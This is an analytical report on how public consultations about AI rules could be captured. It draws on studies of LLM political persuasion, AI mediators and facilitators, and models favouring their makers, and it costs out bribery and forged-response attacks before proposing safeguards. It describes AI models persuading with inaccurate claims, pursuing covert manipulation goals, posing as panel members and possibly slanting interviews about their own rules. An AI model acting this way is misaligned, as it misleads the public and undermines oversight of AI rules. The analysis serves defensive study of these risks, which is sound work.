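*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Nineteen language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group, a conversation with one of the strongest models moved people by about 9 to 12 points. Reading a 200-word message written by a model moved them by 6 or 7.

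Training and instructions mattered more than the size of the model. The researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power in the initial training adds 1.6 points, whereas two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the chatbot produced at least 12 replies and sent the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open-source models achieved without it, and made a very small model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. An attacker can therefore avoid the big developers' safeguards by training their own model.

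Of eight instructions, telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the AI to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a side effect, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

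In a later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched 6,923 people with either a chatbot or a skilled human persuader, without telling them which.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
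| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could earn bonuses for doing well. Many of them then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied the arguments it would have made in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the rise could be due to chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI in that round.

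The AI lost its lead over human debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and came in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

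AI can also persuade better than political advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people, with one question about the minimum wage and one about college fees for illegal immigrants. On college fees, a campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average, but the conversations lasted longer than the video, which ran for a minute at most. These figures are changes in the share of people who took the side being argued for, so they are not comparable with average movements on a 100-point scale.

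In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). Telling the models to use facts increased the effect of Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 points to 11.0, so the advice from the 2025 experiments does not hold for every model. The models almost never refused to argue for the side they were given. All of them now have successors.

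These results have two limits. First, everyone in the experiments had agreed to take part and was paid, about £12 an hour in the comparison with debaters. Few people would spend 14 minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot without being paid. Second, most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of it remained after a month. In the comparison with debaters, it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, although by then the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the conversation.

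### When panel members consult a chatbot

Like participants in the experiments, panel members are paid to listen, though for days rather than minutes. The experiments therefore resemble a panel more than they do everyday life. An attacker could offer members a free chatbot for background reading or tamper with an assistant they use at home between sessions.

Suppose 22 members of a 25-person panel support a recommendation that needs 20 votes. It fails if at least three of them change sides. Chen and colleagues' models won over 8 to 12 of every 100 people when they argued against a policy those people had supported. If all 22 supporters talk to a slanted chatbot the evening before the vote and each has a 12% chance of changing sides, the recommendation fails half the time. On a panel of 100 with 88 supporters, it fails 74% of the time, and the larger panel is easier to block because the chatbot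 reaches everyone on it.

The attacker's chance of success depends heavily on when the members vote. If only 40% of the persuasive effect remains by then, as it might after a month, the chance of capturing the panel of 25 drops from 50% to 9%.

The calculation leaves out the other influences on a panel. In all these experiments, people talked to one partner and heard no rebuttal, while panel members hear opposing experts, argue with each other and have time to check what they have read. Learning about the subject may also help them resist persuasion a little. In the comparison with debaters, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

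Opposing experts can only answer claims they hear about. If each of 25 members has a private conversation containing 37 claims, the experts miss more than 900 claims. Organisers could provide one chatbot for the whole panel and publish its conversations to everybody in the room, including the experts. They could also limit the length and speed of its replies, but it would still have as much influence as a very good debater. Telling members that they are talking to an AI is worthwhile for other reasons, but in experiments so far, labels have not made AI-written messages less persuasive.

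Panel members who use different chatbots may still receive similar advice. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models from different developers. The models were not told to persuade anyone. Most participants discussed policy proposals, about half of which concerned how chatbots should behave, such as whether a chatbot may use past conversations to personalise its answers. The rest talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views, and the six models moved opinion in very similar ways. Members with six different assistants may therefore be influenced almost as if they all used the same one, which would reduce the panel's effective sample size.

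Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with those in four deliberative polls on the same proposals. Opinions tended to move the same way in both, which is fairly reassuring. But unlike the polls, the chatbots didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, which other members of a panel are less likely to do.

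The comparison also depends on the polls being fair. For the proposals about chatbots, the standard was a forum that Meta, a chatbot developer, had helped to organise. If the forum's briefing had favoured the industry, a chatbot with the same slant would have scored well.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on an issue with an AI's help before a group discussion. Their opinions moved by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale before they met, compared with 0.24 in the control group. The control group then moved more during the discussion, and the total change was about the same in both groups. If that holds generally, a private conversation with an AI may replace some of the other members' influence instead of adding to it. But the AI in this study was not trying to persuade anyone, and a slanted one might leave people with different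 opinions.

An AI could also join an online panel by posing as a member, or a real member could read out what a chatbot writes. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) finds that AI agents can shift what people agree on even when they take part as ordinary members. Where the agents' influence was strong, groups agreed on vaguer and more abstract expressions, and an outsider might not have noticed anything unusual. A video call and an identity check would keep out most impostors, but they wouldn't stop a real member from reading out a chatbot's words.

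### Reaching thousands of respondents

How far a chatbot can shift the result of mass input depends mainly on how many respondents it reaches. If it moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale and one respondent in ten talks to it beforehand, the average answer moves by 1 point. Moving the average by 5 points would require reaching half the respondents. An outsider would have to find them, get their attention and hold it for ten minutes. In an open call, submitting false answers would be far easier.

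Persuasion is more useful against a probability sample, which false identities can hardly enter. The attacker doesn't know whom the organisers will draw, so he has to influence the whole population to influence the sample. Very few actors could do that, but the company behind a popular assistant could, since hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. An employee or intruder who could change the assistant's instructions might too. The effect on people's opinions fades, but it would need to last only as long as the survey.

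A respondent may well consult an AI assistant about the survey itself. Someone asked whether chatbots should remember conversations might ask a chatbot for the arguments and answer five minutes later, with no expert or other participant to contradict it. Organisers can include a short, balanced briefing with the survey, but respondents may not read it.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health, as part of nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. In one version they also told it to use manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but its success varied by topic and country. In a worldwide consultation, a slanted assistant might therefore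 shift some countries' answers more than others, and the organisers could mistake this for a cultural difference.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that the number of manipulative techniques in a conversation did not reliably predict whether the manipulation worked. An auditor who finds few obvious tricks in an assistant's conversations therefore can't conclude that the assistant had little influence. Measuring people's opinions before and after they use the assistant is more informative. Outsiders can do this with any public assistant, if it responds to them the same way it responds to everyone else.

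### AI facilitators and group statements

Someone who controls the AI that runs the discussion doesn't need to persuade participants from outside. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024. It uses one model to draft several joint statements from what each member of a group has written, and another to predict how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticise the most promising draft, and the system revises it.

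*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that researchers tested an AI mediator on 5,734 UK residents in 2023. Just over 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first drafts reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after members criticized the drafts, it gave the minority more weight than its share of the group.

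None of this was capture, but an operator could exploit the design, because several drafts may be almost equally acceptable to a group and still differ in ways that matter to a developer. Members might, for instance, endorse "chatbots should protect users' privacy" and "chatbots should delete conversations on request" about equally. An operator who always put forward the vaguer of two such drafts would get a genuine majority for it every time. The 2025 persuasion experiments used a very similar setup, in which one model wrote several replies and another chose between them. An operator could turn a mediator into a persuader by changing only the criterion the second model uses to choose.

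Participants can also attack the mediator by planting instructions in their comments. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) finds that models that reason before they answer are harder to fool this way.

Other researchers have put AI into live discussions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups were asked to choose the best city for a sporting event, with each member holding different information. An AI facilitator got people to share more of what they knew, but neither it nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice. A newer experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), found that AI facilitation improved groups' decisions. Both tasks had a correct answer, so we can learn little from them about an AI that guides a discussion of values.

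In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three discuss by text for five minutes how to divide money between charities, a question with no correct answer. The results determined how $7,200 in real donations was divided. Across two experiments with 879 people, AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they did change where some of the money went. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, one type lowered the share for a women's charity by 5.5 percentage points and another lowered it by 3.8 points.

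The facilitators had not been told to favour or oppose any charity. The transcripts suggest that they often repeated and formalised whatever division a member proposed, even an unusual one, and that the group then used it as a starting point. A panel member who understood this could propose an extreme division early, and even an honest facilitator could turn it into the group's starting point.

Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and they trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitator influenced the result. Many said it had made the discussion more inclusive, although people's shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. In the first experiment, two of the three models wrote more than four-fifths of the words in their groups. High fairness ratings from members are therefore weak evidence that a facilitator had no effect.

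The shifts came from an exploratory analysis of several charities, so some may not replicate. Groups on a real panel are larger and have much more time. Parisi and colleagues also had no human facilitators for comparison, and the human facilitators in São Tomé and Príncipe appear to have influenced their groups a good deal.

No published experiment seems to have given an AI facilitator a secret side to support, as Spada and Vreeland did with graduate students at Yale. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could tell the same model to stay neutral in some groups and favour one option in others, then check whether the members, or an auditor with the transcripts, could identify the groups with the biased facilitator.

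Automated moderators may be safest when they do the least. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford platform, which more than 30,000 people had used by the end of 2025. The platform manages the agenda and a queue of speakers, who had up to 45 seconds each in the forums covered by *Beyond Polarization* (2026). In a randomized Finnish trial, opinions shifted by similar amounts whether people met in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or on this platform without one.

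The platform can privately encourage quiet participants to speak and offer them arguments that the group has hardly discussed. This is useful if the suggestions are balanced. If they are slanted, nobody in the room can notice the pattern, because each participant sees only their own prompts. Organisers could reveal it by publishing every prompt after the session.

An AI facilitator can also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes an experiment in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology. A developer that announces an AI facilitator in its invitations may therefore get a panel friendlier to AI.

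### A model that helps set its own rules

The conflict of interest is greatest when people are deciding how a model should behave and the same model is used to inform them, interview them or write up their answers. The developer may have trained the model, on purpose or by accident, to present the company favourably. The model may also have developed other preferences that nobody intended.

Researchers have found some signs that AI models favour the companies that made them, though not in every model. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether models openly discuss their makers' controversies, and found that some companies' models played them down. It did not establish whether the companies wanted this. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI by 2035, varying the company named in the question. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2%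 higher when the company was Anthropic, its maker. Two of OpenAI's models did not favour OpenAI, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

These differences are small, and they concern forecasts about technology rather than rules for chatbots. But a developer can't remove such a lean just by asking the model to be fair. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured options associated with themselves, and that telling them to be neutral usually made no difference. Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave better.

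In the largest real example of a model asking people about itself, Claude interviewed its users for Anthropic and sorted their answers. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that one question was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. That is a natural way to learn about people's hopes, and Claude also asked about their fears. Anthropic also gives the results from its interviewing tool to human researchers to analyze.

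Nothing published suggests that Claude slanted the interviews, but an interviewer has many chances to do so. Suppose a user says that a chatbot flatters her too much. The interviewer could ask for an example, or ask whether the encouragement has ever helped her. Either is a reasonable follow-up, but over thousands of interviews the choice could change how common the complaint appears. When the same model later sorts the answers, it could file the complaint under "tone" rather than "honesty", and a researcher who read only the totals would not see either choice.

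If a developer retrains its model to match each consultation, a lean towards the model's current position fades, but a constant push in one direction persists. Suppose the public would rate the right level of caution for a chatbot at 60 out of 100, the present model is at 40, and talking to it moves people a fifth of the way towards its position. The consultation then produces 56. If the developer retrains the model to match, the next consultation produces 59.2, and the original lean has almost gone. But if every new version of the model moves people 5 points towards less caution, every consultation produces 55. A fixed commercial interest, or an aim that survives retraining, would have this second effect.

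Using another company's model would only partly resolve the conflict for developers. Competitors also gain if the public accepts loose rules for chatbots, and the six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested had very similar effects.

A developer can measure how much its model influences the answers by randomly assigning half the participants to the model and half to trained people or a simple written questionnaire. If Anthropic had split its 80,508 interviews this way, it would have had a good chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A panel of 40 split the same way would reliably detect only a difference of more than 40 points, so its organisers would have to test a chatbot on a few thousand other people before using it with the panel.

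## The cost of capturing each method, and how to combine them

Suppose an AI developer drafts a principle that its chatbot should warn anyone who asks for betting tips that most gamblers lose money. A betting company wants the principle dropped. Whichever consultation method the developer uses, it will keep the principle only if at least 80% of the people it consults approve. If everyone answers honestly, 84% will approve, so the company has to push support below 80%.

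### What the company would have to pay

On a panel of 100, the company must get five of the 84 supporters to switch sides. At $120,000 each, the amount plotters offered a Minnesota juror, five votes would cost $600,000. But that juror refused the money and called the police. Some jurors in Florida accepted $15,000 or $20,000, which would bring the total to $100,000 or less.

The risk of exposure probably deters bribery more than the price does. If half the members would accept a bribe and half would report it, the company has a 3% chance of getting five acceptances before the first report. If it approaches members through friends and nine in ten accept, that chance rises to 59%.

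In an opt-in survey of 1,000 people, 49 false answers are enough to capture the result. Generating them with a language model costs $2.45, at $0.05 each. The company also needs accounts that the survey firm trusts and selects. If the firm samples at random from 200,000 active accounts, the company needs about 9,800 of them. At an assumed $10 per account, these would cost $98,000, though the company could reuse them in other surveys. If the firm takes whoever answers first, 49 accounts might be enough, at a cost of $490.

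A survey that draws postal addresses is much harder to enter. Even if every household the company controls replies and only 5% of other households do, the company needs to control about 330,000 American households. An open call with 1,000 honest replies takes only 51 extra comments, which cost $25 at the 2017 price of $0.49 each. Even with 80,000 honest replies, the cost would be only about $2,000.

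| Method | Cheapest route from outside | Number needed | Rough price | Chance of exposure | Can organisers rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 100 | Bribe members | 5 people | $600,000 | 41–97% | Yes, with new members, but slowly and at great expense |
| Opt-in survey of 1,000 | Synthetic respondents | 49 answers from 9,800 accounts | $98,000, nearly all for accounts | Low, unless the firm links the accounts | Within days, but the false accounts are still on the list |
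| Address-based survey of 1,000 | Pay households | 330,000 households | $3.3 million at $10 each | Almost certain | Within weeks, with fresh addresses |
| Open call, 1,000 honest replies | Forged comments | 51 comments | $25 | About 14% | Yes, but the company can come back |

The 14% figure applies if the organisers write to 100 senders picked at random. About five of those senders would be false. Invented people never reply, and if only 3% of people reply, as in Southern California, the organisers will probably hear from none of the five.

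Blocking a principle is easier than adding one. Suppose the company wanted to add a principle that chatbots should recommend its website, and only 16% of people supported it. The company would have to buy 64 votes on the panel, for $7.7 million, but would need only 3,200 comments in the open call, for about $1,600.

### If the company controls a shared source

These prices assume that the company has to win answers one by one. It may need only one bribe if it secretly pays the person who writes the briefing, or can change the instructions of a chatbot that everyone consults.

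If the shared source gives each supporter a 10% chance of changing sides, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues measured for chatbots arguing against a policy, there is a 93% chance that at least five of the panel's 84 supporters switch. In a survey of 1,000, about 84 supporters switch and the principle almost certainly fails. The address-based survey, which was the most expensive to capture, now costs no more to capture than the others. This attack works on every method except an open call without a common briefing or chatbot, but forged comments are so cheap that the company would hardly need it there.

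As in the Tanzanian experiment, background material alone may change few minds. O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter (2012), in *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change*, studied a pilot citizens' assembly in Ireland in 2011, during the country's debt crisis. About 100 people read papers by experts, heard the experts speak and discussed the issues for a weekend. Another 101 people received the papers on the economy but did not meet. Opposition to selling state assets rose from 49% to 91% among those who met, and went from 53% to 49% among those who only received the papers.

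The assembly had heard two advocates on the economy, one for raising taxes and one for cutting spending, but the two agreed on state assets and on student fees. Those were the only two questions on which individual members changed their minds significantly more than the readers did. Nothing suggests that anyone arranged this, but somebody who picked both speakers could have produced the same pattern. The papers set out both sides, so the readers' steadiness doesn't prove that a slanted paper would fail to sway them.

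### The public proposes and a panel decides

One way to combine the methods is to let anyone suggest principles in an open call and have a panel decide which to adopt. The betting company could still send thousands of forged comments, but the comments would only put ideas in front of the panel and would not count as votes.

Somebody still has to cut the suggestions down to a list, as in Anthropic's 2023 exercise, and a large number of fake submissions could hide a good idea. Organisers could give the panel the most popular suggestions plus a random selection of the rest, and let members ask for anything missing.

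Stanford's industry-wide forum on AI agents used a loose version of this sequence. More than a thousand people in many countries first answered questions about AI agents, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* explains that their answers informed the forum. The 503 people who then deliberated did not have to follow those answers.

Bouricius (2013), in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, designed a fuller system for making laws, modelled on ancient Athens. He divides the work so that nobody who shapes a proposal also decides on it:

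1. An Agenda Council, drawn by lot from volunteers, picks the subjects. Citizens can also force a subject onto the agenda by petition.
2. Interest Panels of about a dozen volunteers each draft proposals. Anyone may join, including lobbyists.
3. A Review Panel of perhaps 150 people, drawn by lot, hears experts and turns the drafts into a final bill.
4. A Policy Jury of at least 400 people, also drawn by lot, hears the case for and against the bill, then votes by secret ballot without discussing it.

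A separate Rules Council sets the procedures. Lobbyists can write drafts openly at the second step because they have no vote at the fourth.

The final jury is expensive to bribe. With 84% support and a four-fifths rule, the company would have to bribe 17 of the 400 jurors to change the result, and it couldn't check how they voted. A planted juror can't persuade the others, because the jurors don't discuss the question. But if the Irish result holds more widely, people who don't discuss a question may mostly keep the opinions they arrived with, and the jury would then add little to a good survey.

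Bouricius offers the system as a reference design that governments could borrow parts from. Ostbelgien divides the work similarly on a small scale, but its secretariat still gained influence.

Someone also has to be allowed to propose rules. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, a draft paper, proposes that elected legislators write bills and juries of 500 to 1,000 people choose between them. Any single legislator could send a bill to a jury, so party leaders couldn't hold it back. If a developer let outside groups propose rules, each group could have the same right to send its proposals to a jury.

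### A panel drafts and a larger sample ratifies

A panel can also go first and write a principle, and a separate probability sample of the public then votes on the finished text. Respondents don't need four days to decide whether they can accept two sentences about betting.

An attacker must now capture both stages to force a bad principle through. If each stage has an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance of capturing both is 1%. Blocking a good principle requires capturing only one stage, and the chance of that is 19%. Ratification therefore makes it harder for an attacker to add a rule, but easier for our betting company to block one.

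Organisers can fix this by lowering the threshold at the first stage. Suppose the panel can send a principle to the public with 60 votes instead of 80, and the four-fifths rule applies only to the public vote. The company would then have to turn 25 panel members instead of five, at a cost of $3 million. Even if nine in ten accepted, it would have only a 7% chance of turning 25 before someone reported an offer. It could instead attack the address-based survey, but that is harder still.

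In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues tested a similar but cheaper design on rules for AI assistants. They ran it three times, on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Between 200 and 300 Americans first learned about the subject and rated each other's written views. GPT-4 turned the points of agreement into clauses, the organisers chose which to keep, and experts edited them. A second group criticised the draft, and a further 1,000 people voted on the result.

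Each run took two weeks and cost about $10,000, far less than a citizens' assembly. Between 75% and 81% of voters supported the final guidelines, and support was at least 70% in every demographic group the researchers examined.

These votes are encouraging evidence that the method can produce rules most people accept, but weaker evidence that it resists capture, because the stages were not independent. The same team ran every stage on the same platform, recruited all the participants through Prolific, and found the experts through its own contacts. It also compiled the list of arguments for and against the guidelines that people read before voting.

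### Random-sample voting

In *Random-Sample Voting*, the cryptographer David Chaum (2022) designs a ratifying vote that outsiders could check. The organisers shuffle a public list of everyone entitled to vote and publish the new order in encrypted form, so that they can no longer change it. Random numbers that nobody could have known beforehand then determine which positions on the encrypted list get a ballot. After the vote, the organisers reveal the order, and anyone can confirm that the organisers did not pick the voters.

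Voters receive their ballots by post and vote online with printed codes. They can check that the website shows the right code, but nobody else can tell from the code how they voted. Chaum calculates that if 576 of 1,000 sampled voters say yes, the odds are a million to one that a majority of the whole population would too, provided the people sampled vote.

His most unusual idea is the decoy ballot, which looks exactly like a real ballot but isn't counted. Anyone entitled to vote can ask for one and sell it to a vote buyer, who can't tell the difference. To reverse the betting result in a sample of 1,000, the company would have to change 41 votes, which would cost $4,100 at $100 each. If nine in ten ballots on sale were decoys, it would have to buy about 410 ballots for $41,000, and could not be sure how many of them counted.

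The Random-Sample-Voting Project ran a trial at the World Forum for Democracy in Strasbourg in November 2017, but it did not get far enough to test this. The project reported that staff handed 834 real ballots, each with one of five questions, to people entering the sessions. Only 117 people (14%) cast a real vote, and staff had personally persuaded 30 to 40 of them. The whole stack of decoy ballots went missing, although three decoy votes appeared in the count. The project made a cursory check of the published data and knew of no independent audit.

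The software worked, but no question got more than 26 real votes, and 21 more could have reversed any of the five results. Some people may not have voted because the statements seemed obviously true, and others couldn't read any of the three languages on offer. Chaum expects high turnout when each vote carries more weight. Turnout in Strasbourg doesn't support that, though people might behave differently when deciding a question they cared about.

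### Several panels answer the same question

A developer can also convene three panels and follow the majority. If each panel has an independent probability *q* of capture, the probability that at least two are captured is 3*q*²(1−*q*) + *q*³ = 3*q*² − 2*q*³, which is 2.8% when *q* is 10%.

The betting company would have to bribe five members on each of two panels, which doubles its cost to $1.2 million. If half the members would report an offer, its chance of success falls from 3% to 0.1%. This benefit depends on the developer following the majority of the three panels. If the developer required all three to approve, the company could block the principle by capturing any one of them, which would happen 27% of the time.

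The panels also have to be additional, because splitting one panel of 99 into three of 33 would make blocking easier. A faction would need 14 seats, seven on each of two panels, instead of 20.

The formula holds only if the panels share no briefing, speakers or organiser. Suppose three panels share an organiser who has a 5% chance of being captured, and each panel also has a separate 10% chance of being captured. A majority of the panels is then captured 7.7% of the time, and adding more panels can't bring that below 5%.

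Panels described as independent can fall far short of this ideal. Meta's second forum on chatbots, in October 2023, involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) calls it four independent deliberations because the organisers recruited each country's participants separately. But Meta chose the countries, the same survey firm recruited everyone, and all four groups discussed the same 38 proposals on the same platform.

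Some results were similar across the four countries. Compared with people who only answered the surveys, participants in each country became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, though the change in Germany could be due to chance. That result would have been unwelcome to Meta if it had wanted freer use of people's data. Such agreement can mean that a good argument persuaded people in every country, but a shared slant would also produce it.

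Agreement between panels would be more informative if each panel had a different organiser. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a proposal for a worldwide network of partners who each run local dialogues on AI and combine the results in a global report. A corrupt partner would affect only its own dialogue, but whoever wrote the partners' common framework would still influence every dialogue.

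Comparing panels can reveal crude tampering but not five bought votes, because two honest panels of 100 will often differ by up to 10 points when 84% of the public is in favour.

### When a panel and a survey disagree

Suppose an address-based survey finds 84% support for the betting warning, but only 60% of the panel supports it after four days. The betting company says the members learned something, perhaps that people ignore such warnings. An addiction charity says someone rigged the panel.

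As with the Swiss panel, opinion can shift in an industry's favour without the industry having captured the process. In Meta's forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in every country. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes another deliberative poll, with a control group, in which people became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about specific uses.

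Organisers of deliberative polls often survey a control group that doesn't take part. Meta's forum had 1,108 controls. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, on an October 2025 event about Colorado's AI law, compared 202 participants from across the country with 273 controls, and 52 participants from Colorado with 67 controls. Control groups help rule out the possibility that everyone's opinion was changing anyway. In Germany, for example, support for letting people secretly use a chatbot's help in their relationships fell among Meta's controls but hardly changed among its participants, a difference that surveying only the participants would have missed.

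But organisers can't tell capture from learning by comparing the panel with a control group that receives nothing, because a slanted briefing would make the two groups differ, just as learning would. They need a comparison group that reads the panel's briefing without joining the discussion, as in Ireland, to see which part of the process changed people's minds.

| What the organisers see | Where to look first |
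|---|---|
| The readers move as far as the panel | The briefing |
| The panel moves and the readers don't | The speakers and the discussion |
| Only the groups with one particular facilitator move | That facilitator |
| Members' private opinions stay the same, but the recorded vote changes | Bribes, threats or social pressure |

Each of these patterns can have an innocent explanation, so the organisers should replace the suspect part and try again. Suppose support among the readers also drops from 84% to 60%. The organisers could then give a new group a briefing that both the betting company and the charity have approved. If support drops to 60% again, the panel probably learned something. If it stays near 84%, the first briefing was slanted, though not necessarily on purpose.

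The Irish comparison was limited because the readers were people who had said they could not attend, and the researchers could not be certain that they had read the papers. Organisers could do better by randomly assigning volunteers to the panel or the comparison group and asking the readers a few questions about the text.

They can also build a comparison into the panel. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a March 2002 meeting where about 130 residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut discussed their airport and whether towns should share tax revenue. Half the small groups, picked at random, began with the airport and half with taxes. Everyone filled in a questionnaire before switching topics, so each half served as a comparison for the other. All the participants had received the same briefing, so any difference between the halves at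 that point came from the formal sessions.

Those sessions explained much of the change in views on taxes but less of the change on the airport. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* suggests that people had already heard a lot about the airport. Few people have heard as much about the rules for a chatbot, so even an honest discussion may change the views of a panel on AI a lot.

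If the panel uses a chatbot, organisers can compare its effect on people's views with the effect of past deliberative polls on the same questions, as Hewitt and colleagues did. They advise against training models to match the polls, and point out that a chatbot could move people in the same direction by different means. A match would therefore be some evidence that the chatbot was fair, but not proof.

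All of these tests work best against large shifts. Organisers need about 50 people in each group to reliably detect a fall from 84% to 60%, but about 940 to detect a fall from 84% to 79%, which is all the betting company needs. Using a comparison group can reveal a slanted briefing that changes many minds, but will almost never reveal that five members were bribed.
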